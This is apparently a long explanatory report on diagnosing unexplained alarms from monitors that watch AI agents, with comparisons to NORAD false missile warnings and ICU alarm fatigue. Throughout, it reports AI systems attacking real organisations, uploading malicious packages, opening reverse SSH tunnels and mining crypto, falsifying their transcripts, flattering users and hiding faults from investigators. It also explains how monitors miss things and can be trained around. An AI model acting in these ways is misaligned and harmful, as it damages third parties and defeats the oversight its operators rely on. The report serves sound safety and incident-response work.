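Anthropic reported more practical results in October 2026 with a method called self-assessment, in which a model judges the content of its own conversation. It caught 78% of flagged cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Judging a conversation is much easier than telling whether something has altered the model's activations, because the evidence is in the text. A person or another model can read the same conversation and check the verdict.

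Self-assessment could help if one of the six billing files contained hidden instructions, because the agent could point to the suspicious passage. It would be less useful if the cause left no trace in the transcript. At the company's base rate, nearly all of the alarms would still be false.

### What should the company do with the agent's answer?

A model's report that something is wrong can be evidence of a fault even when its explanation doesn't help identify the cause. Suppose the model reports a problem in 30% of sessions with a known fault and 3% of ordinary ones. By the same likelihood-ratio calculation used for other alarms, a report then multiplies the odds of a fault by ten. But if the model is equally likely to blame a typo whether the real cause is a broken tool, an intruder or a backdoor, that explanation doesn't change the odds between those causes.

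The company can measure whether the agent detects a fault and whether it can identify it by planting known faults in some test sessions and none in others. Investigators should ask the agent whether anything is wrong before asking what, and should not suggest a cause, since Lederman and Mahowald's experiment shows how much a clue can help a model name the expected answer. Explanations that vary with the planted faults are useful leads, and investigators should ignore those that don't.

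The timing of the question matters too. If the engineers reload the billing transcript the next day, the model will recompute its activations from the text, and a temporary fault in the original run may be gone by the time they ask about it. To question the model about its original state, the company would have to save the original activations along with the transcript.

A model that is working against the company may also lie about what it has noticed. Lindsey warns that models with better access to their internal states could become better at hiding them, so the company should not close an investigation just because the agent says nothing is wrong. If the agent names something specific, such as a line in one of the six files, an engineer can check that line in a minute, whether or not the agent knows why it behaved as it did.

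## How can an alarm be traced to its cause?

The billing session's score of 10 could come from an unfamiliar input, a broken sensor, a software change, a misused account or a misbehaving model. The company's engineers can narrow this list, starting with the easiest checks. They can also ask the agent what happened, but they would need to verify its answer.

### Check the sensor and the record

The engineers first run the saved transcript through the same version of the model and score it again. If the new score is 9.9, they can rule out a one-off bookkeeping error that attached another session's activations to this one. A score of 2 would have suggested either that error or a temporary fault in the original run. The engineers also rescore a few hundred ordinary sessions. If those scores haven't changed since the monitor was new, the monitor probably hasn't drifted.

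The transcript itself may be false. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of these agents learnt to run one command while their transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions, though all those METR found were small tests of the technique. The company should therefore compare the billing transcript with records the agent could not edit, such as the server's log of commands.

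### Look for similar cases

Next, the engineers search the month's 30 million sessions for activations that depart from normal in the same direction. Suppose they find eight more sessions, each from a different account, so one stolen account can't explain them all. Six of the eight, like the billing session, involve files with comments in Hungarian.

This is a promising lead, but the engineers also have to count the sessions with Hungarian comments that did not look unusual. If 3,000 sessions that month had Hungarian comments and only seven showed this pattern, the comments alone can't cause it.

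A search can also miss cases. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that should have had no internet connection. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a simple filter for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model read the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

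Finding known cases again is a good check on a search, but four cases is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Rerun the session with parts removed

The engineers now rescore the billing transcript six times, leaving out a different file each time. Suppose the score drops to 3 when they leave out the fourth file but stays above 9 the other five times. Then the alarm depends on something in that file.

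Removing a file can make a session look odd, so the engineers should also try replacing it with an ordinary file of the same length. If two files could each set off the alarm, it would still go off after either one was removed. To check for this, they can keep one file at a time and remove the other five.

Rescoring a fixed transcript shows what the detector responds to. To learn why the agent acted as it did, engineers have to edit the transcript, let the agent continue and see what it does. Anthropic did this with an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model might have missed that the company was real, or it might have assumed it had permission. In unedited reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old made almost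 no difference (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The assumption about permission therefore mattered much more than missing that the company was real.

One rerun proves little, because models choose their words partly at random. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. An engineer would need 53 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour this rare at least once.

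Where a rerun starts also matters, because a model tends to continue what it is already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits into a transcript from Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The company should therefore rerun the billing session from the beginning as well as from the middle.

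### Compare with an earlier version of the model

The engineers can also run the same transcript through the previous version of the model. That version needs its own trusted set, because the two versions' activations are not directly comparable. If the older version's monitor doesn't flag the session, the alarm probably depends on something that changed between the versions as well as on the fourth file. If both monitors flag the session, the engineers can rule out the latest update as a necessary cause.

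Investigators should compare model versions on more than one session. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it committed to this plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But when Opus 5 was given the key moment from another incident, involving a research model, it almost never held back. The replays also made each model continue from another model's actions, so they may not show how it would behave from the start.

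None of this is possible without access to the old version. METR could not question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

### Turn the activations into words

The engineers know which file the alarm depends on, but not what the model was computing when it read the file. Three kinds of tool can describe activations in words.

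A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary that it has learnt:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If the dictionary has no feature for what the model is doing, the tool can't report it.

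An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder in the question and added the other model's activations v to the oracle's own activations h at that point:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean length. If v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h has length 10, the formula adds (6, 8). An engineer could insert the activations from the fourth file and ask what the model was trying to do.

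Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with hidden information. When a model was hiding a word in a guessing game, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. It identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. When a model had learnt facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, the oracle got about 14% right for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These are improvements on hard questions, but the oracle still got most answers wrong on two of the three tasks. It also tends to answer even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

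*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less encouraging results. When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, the oracle could not identify what had confused the model. It did better at explaining why a model had changed its mind partway through a problem, but its correct answers mostly repeated words near that point in the text, which an investigator could have found by reading the transcript.

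A natural-language autoencoder produces a description without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns activations h into a written explanation z, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from z alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

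L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. If the activations have a variance of 100 and L is 30, the explanations account for 70% of the variance. The explanations in the study accounted for 60% to 80%.

This training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the explanation is true, and the explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because there is no similar source for checking claims about what a model was "thinking".

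One of the researchers' cases resembles the billing session. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers used a separate method to trace which features had influenced the answer, and the results supported this account. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

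An engineer can also test an explanation by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

A cause's absence from these tools' output is only weak evidence against it. In an audit of a model with a hidden motive, the motive appeared in the output of a natural-language autoencoder that read a layer near the middle, but not in the output of autoencoders that read a later layer.

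Suppose the explanations for the fourth file keep mentioning a Hungarian-speaking user. The file contains Hungarian, so the explanations may only be describing the text rather than confirming the earlier lead. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. Some explanations described the model as building a justification for continuing its attack, but at those points the model was openly writing an argument that its targets were simulated.

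### Search the training data

If a model update contributed to the alarm, the cause may lie in the data used to train the new version. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations suggesting that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence because they predicted such an odd error before finding it. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

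Investigators can easily search in the wrong place. In the hidden-motive audit, the source was a set of invented documents in the early training data. AI agents that could search only the early data did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those with full access assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

A long search may also find no single cause. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real. A classifier flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training was rewarding them. Anthropic also retrained the model from a midpoint with more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median severity of biased reasoning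 was 2 for the retrained model and 4 for the released one. This shows that the exercises help, but not that their absence caused the problem.

The company buys its model, so it would have to send the supplier its findings and ask for this search. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the planned fix would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

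### Can AI agents do the investigating?

Much of this work is repetitive, so the company might give it to an AI agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents find hidden behaviour in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

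The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if a grading model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
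| A helper that writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Agents did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models. For example, the agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the activation tools made the agent slightly less successful on average.

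Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. One model had learnt to write code that returned the expected test answers, which is also what the company fears its billing agent did. The sparse autoencoder picked up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigating agents then asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Some tools also produced false leads. Models with the honesty change often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigating agents spent their time on those.

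A real investigation would be harder in some ways. These agents knew there was something to find, and each had ten guesses. The company would have to test all ten without knowing whether any was right. But it would have a specific alarm to start from, and it could use a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5.

This work can be expensive. In the Hugging Face investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model time, or about $300 per transcript. Even so, how the behaviour had arisen in training was outside the investigation's scope.

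The investigators had to rely on AI reviewers for most of the reading, and these reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, the agent being studied had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents in the attack had approved the change.

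Anthropic found that a monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. One reviewer should therefore read the billing session without the agent's reasoning, and another should read it with the reasoning. The second reading is still useful. In the research model's incident, the same monitor caught the attack only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

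### What counts as a diagnosis?

A diagnosis should pass two tests. It should predict new cases, and removing the supposed cause should stop the alarm.

The engineers' best hypothesis so far is that the new version of the model mishandles Hungarian comments. Before testing it, they write down their predictions that new sessions with Hungarian comments should score above the threshold of 6, and that translating the comments in the fourth file into English should bring the billing session below it. Suppose only one of 20 new Hungarian sessions scores above 6, and the translation lowers the billing session's score only from 10 to 9. The hypothesis has then failed both tests, even though it fitted the similar cases, the fourth file and the explanations of the activations.

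The change has to remove the cause rather than disable the detector. Adding the billing session to the trusted set might stop the alarm whatever its cause. If the engineers suspect that the agent misbehaved, they should also check that the misbehaviour stops.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as the models often stated in their written reasoning. Anthropic had to withdraw this plausible explanation after researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the system was real. With that evidence, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took forbidden actions in about 45% of them, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing the upload by that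 route. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, but nobody has established what produced them.

A false explanation is worse than leaving an alarm unexplained, because people act on it. If Anthropic had kept to its first explanation, it could have fixed the exercises' network settings and left the models' behaviour alone. If the company accepted the Hungarian explanation, it would probably add Hungarian sessions to the trusted set, which could make the detector less sensitive to the real cause. Reviewers would also give the next similar alarm the same label without investigating further.

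While the alarm remains unexplained, the company also still has a reason to pause the agent. If it believes the false explanation, it lets the agent keep running, and its average loss rises from $2,000 to $5,000 under the costs assumed earlier for a cheap pause.

Keeping an investigation open also costs money, and the company may eventually decide that this one isn't worth more of its engineers' time. It should record that as a decision to stop looking, not as a diagnosis. The record would still show that the score is repeatable, that it depends on the fourth file and probably on the new version of the model, and that the Hungarian comments do not explain it. If a similar alarm goes off months later, the engineers can start by comparing that session with the rest of the fourth file.

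## What have people done with alarms they could not explain?

The company's engineers have traced the billing alarm to the fourth file but do not know what caused it, and they still have to decide what to do. Missile-warning crews, intensive-care nurses and AI developers have also had to act on alarms before they knew the cause.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to a US Senate committee, describes its two main kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the heat of burning rocket motors, and radars on the ground then tracked the missiles. Natural events sometimes looked like a rocket motor to a satellite, but there were then no missiles for the radars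 to track.

Staff dealt with warnings in stages, and each stage brought in more senior people.

| Stage | Who took part | Times held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
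| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading towards North America. The other two followed faults in NORAD's computers.

The first of these faults occurred on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The staff could not immediately tell whether the attack was real. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded US defense secretary Harold Brown's account of what happened next. Within a minute, officers at two other command posts noticed that evidence of a real attack was missing. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than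 six minutes after the first alert.

By then some precautions were under way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters and the aircraft from which a president would command US forces in a nuclear war took off. The president was not on board. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert.

The sensors' silence was strong evidence against an attack because they were known to be working and would almost certainly have detected 200 missiles. If a sensor detects 99% of such attacks and rarely gives a false warning, its silence divides the odds of an attack by about 100. Silence from a probe that catches 43% of cases reduces the odds by less than half.

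The officers also needed to see the sensor data without relying on NORAD's computers. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts, which also received NORAD's processed version. The other sensors sent their data only to NORAD. If every sensor had sent its data only to NORAD, one faulty computer could have made all the readings seem to agree, as in the vault where the camera and the pressure plate share a computer.

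The false attack came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls that a distortion. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the test data to reach the live display.

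The safeguards against a repetition did not depend on knowing who or what had made the mistake. Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without first warning and coordinating with everyone concerned, and NORAD set up a separate test facility. Brown told President Carter that the ban had eliminated the possibility of another such incident, but seven months later NORAD's computers gave another false warning of an attack, for a different reason.

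At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines.

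Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, although nobody knew where the error came from. According to Hart and Goldwater, the staff were confident because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this kind of conference also triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. A company should be able to tell its senior staff about an alarm without automatically triggering the next set of emergency measures.

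To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June and waited for the error to recur. It recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, staff contained this alarm without convening a threat assessment conference. The company should reproduce its own alarms on a copy of the system whose output goes only to the investigators.

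Investigators eventually blamed a chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly changed some of these zeros to 2s. However, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again under tests. Staff had reproduced the false messages in the whole system, but not in the chip by itself.

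NORAD removed missile numbers from the line-checking message. It also added a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors. Before June, any indication of an attack had been enough to alert the crews. These changes would have been useful even if the investigators had blamed the wrong chip.

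Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false warnings had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, and they considered starting the bombers' engines prudent because the planes would have only minutes to escape. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, said that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a US official could not rule it out.

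The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the same false warnings could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The crews had recognised the false data, but Hart and Goldwater worried about whether they could have dealt with a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of the error.

The missile crews' experience supports checking an alarm against a different kind of sensor that reports by a separate route. Until that check is done, people should take only precautions they can reverse. The server's log of commands can serve as the check for the billing session. The company should also consider who will notice its precautions, since an intruder who finds the agent paused may realise someone is investigating.

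### Alarms in intensive care

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or another measurement looks abnormal. The nurse then has to find out whether the patient is in danger. When a patient brushes their teeth, the movement can disturb the electrodes and produce a signal that looks like a deadly heart rhythm.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. For each bed, that was 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

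Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. This share, which is not the false-positive rate, ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. A single patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, so we can infer little about a typical patient from the overall figure.

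Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

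The researchers could later explain all but 15 of the 12,671 alarms. A patient's blood pressure shows no pulse when the heart has stopped pumping, but only 28% of the alarms came with a continuous recording of pressure inside an artery. More often the researchers used the monitor's seven electrical views of the heart, called leads, which were enough to judge 94% of the alarms. The bedside screen showed only two of the seven. In 8 of 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, just one lead was free of interference, and it was often not on the screen. A nurse could therefore see what looked like ventricular fibrillation even though the monitor had a clear recording of a normal heartbeat.

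The monitor's settings also caused alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's alarm limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour during this patient's six-day stay. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the irregular rhythm alarm to silent.

Staff can also set off alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an earlier count in a children's intensive care unit, where staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. About 68% were false, and 26% resulted from staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment. The company would have a similar problem if its engineers set off the activation monitor whenever they updated the software around the agent.

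People who hear this many alarms may stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 2010, a patient at a medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate in intensive care* cites a hospital accreditor's report of 98 alarm-related incidents from 2009 to 2012, 80 of them fatal. This count probably misses many incidents that did no lasting harm, so it does not show how often a missed alarm kills.

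*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, although only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to any treatment. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes how overwhelmed staff delay their response, disable alarms, turn the sound off or set dangerously wide limits. New default settings and ordinary staff training did not solve the problem in the unit it studied.

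Drew and colleagues suggest making better use of the evidence that monitors already collect. The software could compare all seven leads before sounding an alarm, prompt nurses to adjust the limits for each patient, and wait before reporting brief changes. In the heart unit, 91% of alarms for one sign of poor blood supply to the heart lasted no more than a minute, but doctors consider the sign meaningful only if it lasts at least a minute. For a patient with a persistent irregular rhythm, Drew and colleagues would have the alarm sound only when the rhythm starts or stops.

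Once reviewers have established that sessions with Hungarian comments are harmless, the company could apply this last idea to them. The monitor would raise an alarm when a project begins to use Hungarian but not in later sessions, so reviewers would learn of the change without having to dismiss the same alarm hundreds of times. More generally, a company should set a monitor's threshold so that it produces no more alarms than staff can investigate. Otherwise the staff will choose which alarms to ignore, and they may choose badly. The company should also show reviewers the most useful evidence, such as the test results and the server log, along with the score.

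### Firewall alerts from ROME's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent that writes code and uses software tools. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach computers on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

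These alerts gave more information than an anomaly score. They showed the kind of traffic and the machines it came from, but not who or what was responsible. The team first treated them as an ordinary security incident, either a break-in by an outsider or a misconfigured network. Both explanations were reasonable, but neither involved the model.

But the violations kept returning, at irregular times and in several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers found in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic.

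Matching times would have been weak evidence without the logs. If an agent runs code 90% of the time, ten unrelated alerts have a 35% chance of all falling within those periods. If it runs code only 5% of the time, the chance is about one in ten trillion. An investigator needs to know how often the agent runs code when there are no alerts. Logs of the commands themselves are better evidence, provided the agent cannot alter them.

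In one case, the agent had set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that lets an outside computer send commands into a network. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop it, because the connection is opened from inside. The agent had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The team concluded that the behaviour had emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. The logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but they do not show which rewards or training examples led to them. As with the November missile warning, the investigators had found the immediate source but had not fully explained how it came about.

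Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by placing tighter restrictions on the model. They also created training tasks with hidden hazards, such as malicious files in a code repository, and examples of an agent completing tasks safely. Restricting network access is useful whatever caused the behaviour. The new training depends more on whether the researchers understood the problem, so it needs a separate test, such as whether the agent still tries to open tunnels when a task gives it the opportunity.

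Anyone investigating a security alert from a machine running an AI agent should consider the agent a possible cause from the start, along with intruders and configuration errors. This requires accurately timestamped logs from both the network and the agent. If the ROME team had found a misconfigured firewall rule on the first morning, it might have fixed the rule and stopped investigating, and the agent would have kept looking for other ways out.

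### Testers who thought a model felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

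The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did both before working out which change in training was responsible.

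OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

The lack of confirmation from other measurements meant much less here than it had for the missile crews. Satellites would have detected a real attack, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. The comparison with users was worse than uninformative. People often like being flattered, so the sycophancy that made a model harmful could also raise its score. Before dismissing a vague alarm because other measurements look good, a company should ask whether those measurements would look different if the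 alarm were right.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, gives a conflicting account of what the testers knew. It says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had called the update too "sycophantic" before launch, but managers approved it anyway because they gave priority to measures of how much people used the product. If so, the managers overruled a specific warning rather than an unexplained one. The Decoder's account is second-hand, and OpenAI had an interest in how its own mistake looked. In both accounts, people inside the company raised concerns, but favourable results from users outweighed them.

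OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and changed its process. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when comparisons with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

One objection to the new rule is that it relies on hindsight. Testers may often feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, too few to measure how often such feelings are right. A rule that let any tester stop any launch could also cause harmful delays. But a delay usually does less harm than giving a faulty model to every ChatGPT user, so the rule could be worthwhile even if the testers were not right very often. A short delay would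 also have given OpenAI time to ask the testers for examples and build a test from what they found.

### Where the comparison with older monitors fails

None of these monitors watched a system that could learn from being watched. A patient's heart does not learn to avoid setting off the bedside monitor, and NORAD's faulty chip could not learn which errors the officers noticed. Soviet planners might have tried to hide a real attack from the satellites, but nothing was trying to hide the faults that caused the false warnings.

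An AI model can learn in this way if its developer uses a monitor's alarms in training. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 training episodes, a firewall catches 90 of them, and the developer penalises the agent for each alarm. The agent might stop misbehaving altogether, or it might stop only the kinds of misbehaviour that the firewall detects. In the second case, the alarms fall from 90 to zero while ten harmful episodes remain. The firewall's true-positive rate is now zero, down from the 90% that the developer measured before training.

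The ROME team described a broader approach than this, with examples of safe behaviour in many situations. The GPT-4o update came closer to the danger, because OpenAI used approval from users as a reward and then treated approval from other users as evidence that the model was ready. The two groups gave their opinions separately, but both could prefer flattery, so the second group's approval was not an independent check on a model trained to please the first.

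A model may also tamper with the evidence. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learnt to falsify their own transcripts, whereas NORAD's officers could trust the satellites to report what they detected.

These differences make a monitor's silence after a repair harder to interpret. When NORAD removed the missile numbers from its line-checking messages, a long period without false warnings was reasonable evidence that the fix had worked. If the company's supplier trains the coding model until the billing monitor no longer goes off, silence could mean that the model has improved or that the monitor can no longer detect the problem. To tell which, the company would need evidence that was not used in the training, such as the server's log of commands or tests that the supplier has never seen.

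## How should an unexplained alarm be escalated and audited?

The engineers looked into the billing alarm because it had the highest score of the month. Even at its stricter setting, the company's monitor raises about a hundred other alarms a day. Someone has to decide who investigates each one, what the agent may do in the meantime and when to stop. Few developers have described how they do this. In GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, researchers say that, as far as they know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about how they review their own agents' actions after the fact.

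### How OpenAI escalates an alarm

By October 2026, OpenAI's system for reviewing its own coding agents had more stages than when Tarre described it in March. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, a model that reviews the activity as layer 1, an investigating agent as layer 2 and an automated investigation as layer 3. In the last stage, people respond.

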